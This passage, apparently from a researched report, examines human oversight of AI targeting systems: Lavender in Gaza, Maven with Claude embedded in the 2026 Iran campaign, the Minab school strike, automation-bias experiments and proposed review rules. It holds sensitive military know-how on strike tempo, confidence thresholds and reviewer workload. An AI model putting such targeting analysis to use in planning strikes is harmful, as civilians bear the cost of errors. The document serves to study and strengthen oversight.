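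The Israeli military replied that its analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the definitions in international law, The Conversation reports. The same article cites an Israeli intelligence officer who had told another outlet that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all". Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two sides' accounts partly compatible, because they mainly dispute what people did after the software had collected the data. The military's account of its rule and the officers' accounts of what some analysts did could both be true if the army did not enforce the rule, or if it counted a very brief look as an examination.

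The officers said they hurried because the list was so long and because most people on it were of little importance. The first reason is weaker than it sounds. Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. Working eight hours a day, 20 officers could have given every name ten minutes in about 39 days, and 100 officers could have given every name an hour in about 46 days. These estimates are rough because the army has not said how many names officers had to check at once. But they suggest that the 20-second checks also reflected how many officers the army assigned and how soon it wanted results.

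Later reporting focused more on the confidence levels that commanders accepted. Each person is scored from 1 to 100, and somebody has to choose the cut-off that makes a person a target. Suppose 1,000 people score 90 or more, and 90 per cent of them are militants, while another 1,000 score between 80 and 89, and 60 per cent of them are militants. A cut-off of 90 puts 100 civilians on the list. With the same software and the same officers checking its output, lowering the cut-off to 80 doubles the length of the list but raises the number of civilians on it to 500.

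### Maven and 1,000 targets in a day

Maven began in the 2010s as Project Maven, which Google designed to help analysts search huge amounts of video. Google withdrew in 2018 after employees objected, and the American company Palantir took over the work, according to Defense One (2026). In February 2024, an official at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said Maven's algorithms had helped identify targets for strikes in Iraq and Syria. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian deaths, describes this as the first public statement of this kind about particular American strikes.

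The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reports that the Maven Smart System suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance as planners prepared for the US and Israeli attack on Iran of 28 February 2026. Maven also helps staff choose munitions and evaluate a strike afterwards. It includes Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, says Claude's job is to scan and summarise documents quickly, while The Decoder attributes some 1,000 suggested targets on the first day to Maven with Claude embedded in it, so it is unclear how much Claude contributed to choosing targets.

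American forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. The first day's total was roughly three times the daily average of about 340. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI cut work that had taken hours or days to seconds, but that people would always decide what to shoot. AI also protected American crews by getting threat intelligence to cockpits faster. The head of Air Force special operations said that it had cut the time needed from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

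How long a person could spend on each target depends on the number of reviewers, which Central Command has not published. If *R* people each spend *H* hours a day on review, *k* people must look at each target, and the force strikes *T* targets a day, the average look lasts

60*RH* / (*kT*) minutes

The assumptions behind the table are that two people review every target and that each reviewer spends half of a 12-hour shift on review. The smallest and largest staffs, 20 people with Maven and 2,000 without it, come from Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's comparison.

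| Reviewers | Time for each look at 1,000 targets a day | At 340 targets a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.6 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 200 | 36 minutes | 1 hour 46 minutes |
| 2,000 | 6 hours | 18 hours |

Reviewers would have had longer for the first day's targets if they had started before the war. Albergotti reports that people normally recheck planned targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If a staff of 20 spread the first day's review over 48 hours, they would have about seven minutes for each look. That might be enough to compare two satellite pictures of a site, but not to investigate a doubt about it.

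The claim about 20 people doing the work of 2,000 concerns labour and includes no error rate for either group. A force could cut most of those jobs without losing any scrutiny if the 2,000 had mostly copied coordinates from one system to another, but it would lose a great deal of scrutiny if many of them had been studying pictures.

Commanders had even less time. Approval usually comes from a three-star commander, according to The Washington Post. A single commander reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours without sleep would have 86 seconds for each. Commanders can approve lists in advance or share the work, but more analysts would not give the approving commander more time.

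### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Teachers had started calling parents to collect their children, and some of those parents were among the dead. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils. Airwars (2026) identified at least 157 dead by name, including 123 children, all aged 13 or younger. Iranian state media initially reported 168 or 175 deaths.

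The school building had once been part of the neighboring base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite pictures show walls between the two since about 2015 and a play area at the school by 2017. But the American target database still listed the building as part of the base. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) describes a preliminary finding, first reported by The New York Times, that Central Command had fired on coordinates from that database. American planners made a similar mistake without AI when they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

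Some reports also say that the military ignored warnings. In the most specific example, an analyst noticed the changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg investigation for this account. If the account is right, the warning never reached the people who approved the strike, so they did not ignore it.

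Staff who work to prevent civilian harm might have noticed the school. Bloomberg's sources said that the Pentagon had cut these staff by about 90 per cent, that Central Command's own team had shrunk from ten people to one, and that nobody from that team had reviewed the site. TribLIVE reported that a Central Command spokesman denied that only one person had the job but gave no other number. A former Pentagon official told TribLIVE that the no-strike list had long been out of date and that work on updating it had stopped.

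The third explanation is over-reliance on AI. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not. That would be an omission error, like those in the simulated flight. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

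Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed people instead. They thought the compound had probably been on a target list for years, and said the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. Both accounts can be true, since analysts may have left a wrong entry in the database, and Maven may then have ranked and recommended it along with hundreds of correct ones. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the original mistake, because an ordinary internet search would have revealed the school. That is plausible for software set up to run such searches, but Maven does not seem to have been used that way.

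Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies people have missed. The change suggests that the staff who expected such warnings had been relying on a feature the system lacked, though it doesn't prove that Maven malfunctioned.

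Anthropic declined to comment to The Washington Post in March. In June, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. But a person can make that decision using a database entry that is ten years out of date.

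The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November 2026, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Cooper had promised in May to make them public. In October, Bloomberg reported that officials planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections of 3 November, according to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026). The report had been almost complete for months. A United Nations fact-finding mission published its conclusions in September. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime and that the failure to update the database went beyond negligence. The State Department said the mission's report was not credible.

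Without the Pentagon's report, we cannot tell whether the inquiry attributes the mistake to the database and the staff cuts or treats whoever approved the coordinates as a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a failure they had little control over.

### What leaks, official statements and journalism can establish

Leaks can establish that something happened but rarely how often. If an officer truthfully describes 20-second approvals, the army's procedures allowed at least some of them. But six officers who chose to speak to a reporter are not a random sample, because people who object to a practice are more likely to talk about it. Nobody can tell from their testimony whether 5 or 95 per cent of approvals were that quick.

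The sources on Minab also knew different parts of what had happened. One person told The Washington Post that the military had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target. Another mentioned an arms depot in the same area and did not know whether the missile had hit the wrong building or the intelligence had been wrong. The first account implies that better aim would not have saved the school, because the missile hit the building the planners had chosen.

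Official statements are good evidence of what the rules are and what a government will defend in public. They are more persuasive when they go against the speaker's interests. American officials who told reporters that their own side had fired the missiles had less reason to invent this than President Donald Trump had to blame Iran, as he did in March. Cooper's assurance that people make the final decisions describes who has authority, but not how long those people looked or what they could see.

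Reporters have had the most success with physical evidence. Eight munitions experts examined a video for The Washington Post and concluded that it appeared to show a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have. Satellite pictures date the walls and the playground to within a year or two, and anyone can check them. Airwars matched the names of the dead across many sources. None of this evidence can show what an analyst saw on screen.

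Stories also change as one outlet repeats another. Erfan's headline says that the Pentagon blamed AI, but the article also lists outdated intelligence and staff cuts. According to Crust News, CNN reported that nobody had ordered the standard intelligence review of the strike, whereas The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* describes the review as delayed. O'Connor still called the school "all-girls" in November, although the prosecutor had counted more boys than girls among the dead pupils. GZERO Media points out that people now blame AI for mistakes even when there is no evidence that anyone used it.

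In a lawsuit against the government in March, Anthropic's lawyers also cited media reports for the claim that the Pentagon had used the company's tools to attack Iran.

### Over-trust, loose thresholds or too little time

Reports from both wars tend not to distinguish between three explanations for wrong strikes. Reviewers may have trusted the machine too much, commanders may have accepted too much doubt, or there may have been too many targets to check. Any of the three could cause the same number of wrong strikes. The table shows a hypothetical staff that receives 1,000 recommended targets.

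| | Wrong targets recommended | Files reviewers open | Mistakes they catch in opened files | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review | 100 | All | Half | 50 |
| Over-trust | 100 | All | One in ten | 90 |
| Loose threshold | 180 | All | Half | 90 |
| Too little time | 100 | One in five | Half | 90 |

An outsider who could count only the wrong strikes would find 90 in each of the last three cases. To tell the cases apart, the outsider would need the machine's cut-off score, the written orders, the staff rosters, and logs of which files people opened and for how long. Armed forces have this information, or could collect it, but have not published it for Gaza or Iran.

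The public evidence from Gaza fits loose thresholds best. The officers said that intelligence staff knew Lavender was wrong about one time in ten. The army still approved Lavender's lists and did not require a thorough check. An officer could follow that policy without overestimating the system's accuracy. Some officers may also have trusted it too much, but an officer who checked only a target's sex left no evidence of what they would have believed after reading the file.

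Lack of time partly explains Minab. Staff had minutes for work that had once taken hours, and The Washington Post's sources thought staff might not have rechecked older targets. They also thought the size of the database could have overwhelmed the analysts who maintained it. But the pace of the first day cannot explain why the entry was still wrong. The analyst had noticed the changes about seven years earlier, and a force that plans for a war over decades can check its fixed targets before the war starts.

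The evidence for over-trust at Minab is weaker, and consists mainly of the report that some staff expected Maven to catch old intelligence. They may have misunderstood what the software did without being especially inclined to trust it. If nobody had told them that Maven did not check the age of its data, their training was partly at fault. Automation bias would be a better description if they had been told and relied on it anyway.

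The explanations also overlap, because commanders decide how many targets to strike in a day and how many people will check them, so a lack of time can result from their own choices. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI could speed up this kind of error if it merely copied existing work. Lewis thought the biggest risk was that nobody would check the results afterwards. A force cannot learn which of the three problems it has if it does not study who its strikes killed.

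### More strikes within the law

A force could solve all three problems and still cause far more destruction than before. Yahli Shereshevsky, whose experiment found no automation bias among Israeli personnel, makes this argument with Yuval Shany, a lawyer at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. The law of war does not oblige an army to attack every lawful target. Armies have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they could not find and strike everything the law allowed. Shereshevsky and Shany call this "restraint" and fear that fast software will reduce it by removing the practical limits.

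The law requires attackers to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage one attack at a time, so it sets no limit on the total harm. Suppose a staff finds 100 lawful targets in a month and each strike kills two civilians on average, 200 in all. Software then finds 1,000 lawful targets and helps planners choose better weapons, so that each strike kills only one civilian on average. Total deaths rise to 1,000, but a force that reported only the average would appear to have become more humane.

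Shereshevsky and Shany suggest tightening the law for strikes that use such software. Courts could presume a strike illegal if it harmed more than a fixed number of civilians, or the law could ban attacks that harm civilians unless the target is high-value. Shereshevsky acknowledges that "high-value" is hard to define, and that a stricter rule might encourage defenders to hide more of their forces among civilians.

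The Iran war gives the argument some support. In July, Cooper reportedly told the Pentagon and the White House that American forces had mostly exhausted their list of targets. If so, the number of targets on the list had come to limit the campaign, and software that finds more targets would raise that limit. Yet Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers in November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of their strikes with military victory. A commander who makes that mistake has little reason not to strike a lawful target.

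As Shereshevsky says, the argument is theoretical. It depends on a comparison nobody has been able to make. In a bitter urban war, an army without the software might cause much less destruction, or it might strike every target its staff could find by hand.

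## Training, display design and rules as remedies

Training could have taught Central Command's planners that Maven did not check the age of its data, and a different display could have shown a date beside each entry. Researchers have tested both kinds of remedy, mostly on small groups over short periods. Governments have also written rules about human judgment, but few include a way to measure it.

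### Letting trainees meet a machine's mistakes

Warning people that a machine can be wrong does little by itself. The students in the simulated flight had been warned and still followed most of the computer's wrong instructions. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated plant with a computer that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. Some received wrong diagnoses during training, while the others were only told that these could happen. The first group later looked up more of the information needed to check a diagnosis, though the training did not fully solve the problem. People who accepted a wrong diagnosis tended to be those who had checked least.

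That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a missile crew would still be checking after six quiet months. And no one has tested whether West Point's training is why its cadets resisted wrong advice.

Instructors also have to decide how many mistakes to include. If a machine is wrong once in 100 cases, a trainee who works through 50 cases has a 61 per cent chance of seeing no mistakes (0.99⁵⁰). An instructor can avoid this by making the machine wrong in 15 of the 50 cases, but the trainee may then think it fails 30 per cent of the time. The Australian trainees, whose labels were wrong half the time, often stopped trusting the labels after one mistake. Trainees therefore need to know the machine's real error rate as well as what its errors look like.

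### Showing confidence and reasons

Showing a machine's confidence in its advice could help people choose which cases to check. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested this in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information* with 30 instructor pilots, who flew a simulator in icing conditions while a computer advised them how to respond. Pilots who saw a continuously updated estimate of the computer's confidence stalled less often than those who knew only its overall reliability. They were also more likely to reverse a response that was not working.

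Better-calibrated trust does not always produce better decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that people relied on a model more appropriately when they saw its confidence in each answer, but their joint decisions with the model became no more accurate. Seeing that the model's confidence is low helps a person little unless they have information that the model does not have. A targeting analyst who has watched the same road for a year may have such information, but one who sees only the images given to the model may not.

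Explanations carry a clearer risk. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. Citations had the same effect on the doctors who used a language model. The Israeli experiment could not show whether its explanations also had this effect.

A display might work better if it showed reasons to doubt a target. A note such as "Building last checked in 2016" gives an officer a reason to look again, whereas a list of three intercepted calls mostly encourages agreement. The experiments with citations and explanations did not test that kind of warning.

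### Making people decide first

A person who labels a picture before seeing the software's label cannot simply copy it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this approach and two others with 199 people who chose healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to choose before seeing the AI's answer, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only on request. All three designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with simply showing the AI's answer and an explanation. People rated the most helpful designs worst, so tired staff might well look for ways around them. The designs also helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than those who do not.

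In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) gave an AI tool to 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the tool's findings agreed with it less often, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Recording an answer first did not make them take longer.

An analyst's independence from the software is still valuable if staffs use disagreements well. Suppose an analyst labels 80 of 100 vehicles correctly and software labels 90 correctly, with independent errors and only two possible labels. Both label 72 vehicles correctly and two incorrectly, so when they agree, they are right 97 per cent of the time (72 ÷ 74). A second analyst can concentrate on the 26 vehicles on which they disagree. If the first analyst sees the software's label and always accepts it, they agree every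 time but are right only 90 per cent of the time.

Targeting software makes it harder for analysts to judge a vehicle independently, because the software has usually selected it before they see it. A display could still hide the software's label and score until the analyst has recorded a judgment, but this would not help if a decoy fooled both the software and the analyst.

### Accountability, workload and practice by hand

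Holding reviewers accountable is meant to counter automation bias and the diffusion of responsibility. In a 2000 flight simulation by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, people made fewer errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or their overall performance. An officer who answers mainly for the number of targets approved each day has an incentive to check less. A review can also end up blaming the nearest person unless it covers whoever set the pace and the staffing.

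Other remedies aim to keep operators ready to take over. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, had people monitor an automated engine display while flying a simulator. For the first 40 minutes, participants caught few of the automation's failures. Some then did the engine task by hand for ten minutes. After returning it to the computer, they caught significantly more failures than people whose task had stayed automated. The improvement was similar whether everyone took the task back at a set time or only those who had been monitoring badly did.

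A computer can also adjust its help to a person's workload. In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, Parasuraman, Cosenzo and de Visser (2009) had people supervise simulated drones and ground vehicles while watching for changes on a map. A target-recognition aid helped them notice changes and lowered their workload. It helped more when it switched on only for people who had begun to miss changes than when it stayed on throughout. But a system that changes modes by itself can cause takeover surprise. A person can lose track of a mode even when it stays the same, as the director who readied the Patriot launchers in 2003 did.

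Practice without the machine is meant to keep skills from fading. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand-flying were still fairly good, but they had more trouble keeping track of where they were, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. If the same is true of air defence, crews should spend their manual practice identifying doubtful tracks rather than rehearsing the firing sequence, which is the skill that would fade least.

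### The American directive

The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons (last revised in January 2023, as of summer 2026) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Weapons must pass realistic tests, and trained operators must be able to understand the controls. According to AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry in a database of AI rules, people must also be able to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways. Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Weapons that attack only targets a person has selected do not need this approval, and neither do some supervised systems that defend bases and ships.

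Lawfare points out that the directive does not ban any type of weapon. The directive also does not require a person in the loop, although even some officers have thought it did. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, corrects a colonel who said in 2021 that policy required a human to authorise each engagement at some point.

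The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic objects that neither version of the directive makes clear what an "appropriate" level of judgment is. The deputy defence secretary can also waive most of the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". In 2019, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. Congress has since passed a section on notification of waivers, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*.

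On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The update was due by 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which contains the order, criticizes earlier administrations for slowing the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy", but it also calls for AI that is reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, without specifying how quickly or reliably people must be able to do so.

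A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a fast rewrite. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce them if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

The memorandum also orders an AI curriculum for national security staff, covering what current systems can and cannot do. Horowitz and Kahn's results give some reason to worry about short general courses, so it would be safer to have staff practice with the mistakes of the particular system they will use.

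### Software that only recommends

Drone software that picks out tanks for the operator is part of a weapon system, so the directive covers it. A program that sends a list of targets to a headquarters, where officers assign them to available aircraft, is much harder to fit under rules for weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive does not cover the use of AI or set specific protocols for testing it.

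The fact that a person still has to approve any strike would be a good reason for exempting such software from weapons review if that person reliably caught the software's mistakes, but the directive does not require the Pentagon to find out. If every program that supports targeting were treated as a weapon, though, even a spreadsheet of coordinates might need a weapons review. A narrower rule could cover software that nominates or ranks targets and exclude software that only stores or displays information.

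Several bills in the US Senate move in this direction. One, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, which Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June, would apply its design rules to any "artificial intelligence capability" the Pentagon uses. Operators would take regular tests in identifying targets by hand, retrain when the software changed, and be able to report doubts about a system without fear of reprisal. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of machines selecting targets against orders, even if nobody attacked those targets. Investigators of the Patriot shootdowns lacked this kind of record of mistakes that people had caught.

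Kelly's bill would also require published benchmarks for how well people and machines perform together. Of these proposals, this comes closest to requiring a tested error-catching rate, but the benchmarks would cover only AI in autonomous weapons, so they might not apply to software like Maven.

Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, another U.S. Senate bill, covers weapon systems that use AI to recommend targets, even if a person selects them. Such systems would have to show operators information about the quality of the data they rely on. This might have exposed the old entry for the school in Minab if the rule had covered the software involved. The bill would also hold a "designated commander", the highest-ranking officer with command authority over the system, accountable for each attack or class of attacks. That officer may be far removed from the analyst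 checking the picture. Analysts who believe a senior officer will answer for everything may feel less responsible themselves.

The Senate Armed Services Committee put parts of Kelly's bill into its draft of the annual defence act in June, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft requires records of how systems select targets and a collection of reports on failures and near misses. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that systems work against an enemy who adapts, but the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, reported that the House draft contained no comparable requirements for human oversight.

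### The Political Declaration and the UN talks

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in 2023 and dozens of countries have endorsed, calls on states to train people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits, so that they can judge each situation and reduce the risk of automation bias. It is broader than the directive because its definition of military AI includes decision-support systems. But the declaration is not legally binding, and a state could satisfy this provision with minimal training.

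Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. In 2025, the working text of the treaty's expert group described autonomous weapons as systems that can identify or select a target and attack it without human intervention. A program whose recommendations a commander approves after 20 seconds would fall outside that description, because a person has intervened. The text also called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", including limits on the targets, area and duration of an attack.

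The 128 parties to the CCW met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what to do next. More than 100 states wanted new law, and seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. The talks ran overnight and ended shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate one, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. The CCW works by consensus, so a single objection was enough to block the mandate. States agreed only "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that might not be legally binding.

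The Guardian's account and Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) both emphasise Russian objections. Stanciuc also reports that talks will continue until 2028. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to American opposition as well.

### What the rules measure

| Rule | Status | Covers software that only recommends targets? | Most measurable demand on people |
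|---|---|---|---|
| US directive, 2023 version | Issued by the Pentagon | Only as part of a weapon | Training and realistic tests |
| Political Declaration | Not binding | Yes | Training to reduce automation bias |
| Kelly's bill | Proposed | Yes, but not for the benchmarks | Regular tests of manual identification |
| Schiff's bill | Proposed | Only as part of a weapon | Quarterly review of training |
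| UN talks | No agreed rules | Not in the 2025 working text | None |

None of these sets a minimum review time, a share of wrong recommendations that reviewers must catch, or a limit on approvals per hour.

A minimum review time would be the easiest rule to write. If two people had to spend ten minutes each on every target, 1,000 targets would take 333 hours of work, or 56 people each reviewing for six hours a day. At the average pace of the Iran campaign, about 340 targets a day, 19 people would be enough. The rule would have been practical for most of the campaign but would have required many more reviewers on the first day. But an officer could leave a file open for ten minutes without reading it. An hourly limit on approvals has the same weakness, though it would stop a commander from approving a hundred targets at once.

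The share of errors that reviewers catch is a more relevant measure. Airports already test their security staff by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage. A targeting staff could insert false recommendations into its queue, with a safeguard to prevent anyone from ordering a strike on them. If reviewers caught 45 of 50, the true rate would probably lie between 79 and 96 per cent. Testers would also have to count how many sound targets the reviewers rejected, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error. Regular test cases might also keep reviewers alert, as varying the computer's reliability did in the monitoring experiment.

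### A legal minimum of human involvement

Dozens of states have favoured a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people or operate without meaningful human control, and regulate the rest to ensure such control (Human Rights Watch, 2023). One argument for putting these rules into law, and extending them to targets recommended by machines, is that a force under pressure can easily drop a safeguard that is only policy. The Pentagon reportedly cut most of its staff for preventing civilian harm before the Iran war, and an American official can waive most of the senior review that the directive requires. A legal minimum would also protect officers who wanted to take longer to decide than their superiors liked.

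The military case against a minimum review time is strongest in air defence. The hypothetical missile crew described earlier had 52 seconds, or 17 if the object flew twice as fast, so even a one-minute rule would in effect forbid it to fire. An enemy who knew the rule could also send more missiles at once than the crew could lawfully engage. Jamming can cut the link to the person whose approval the law requires. A fixed rule may also become outdated, because a reviewer who improves the results of today's software could worsen those of a better program.

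Supporters of faster adoption also argue that rivals will not accept the same limits. The White House memorandum accuses competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". That is a good reason to avoid a rule that would lose an air battle. But it hardly justifies skipping ten minutes of checking on a building that has been on a target list for years, since a rival gains little from that delay unless the target is about to move.

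The objections therefore apply mostly to a single minimum review time for every attack. A law could require tested reviewers and a minimum time for planned strikes on fixed targets, and allow supervised automatic fire against incoming missiles. Kelly's bill already protects systems that intercept incoming threats under human supervision. Cases in between are harder, such as a launcher that may drive away in five minutes. A legislature would have to decide how many launchers it would let escape to avoid bombing a lorry or a bus by mistake. To decide that, it would need error rates that armed forces have not published.

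Enforcing such a minimum between countries would be harder still. Inspectors can count missiles, but they would need a force's secret logs to learn how long an officer looked at a target, and a government could alter those logs before handing them over. A national law would be easier to enforce if inspectors with security clearance could run their own test cases without warning.
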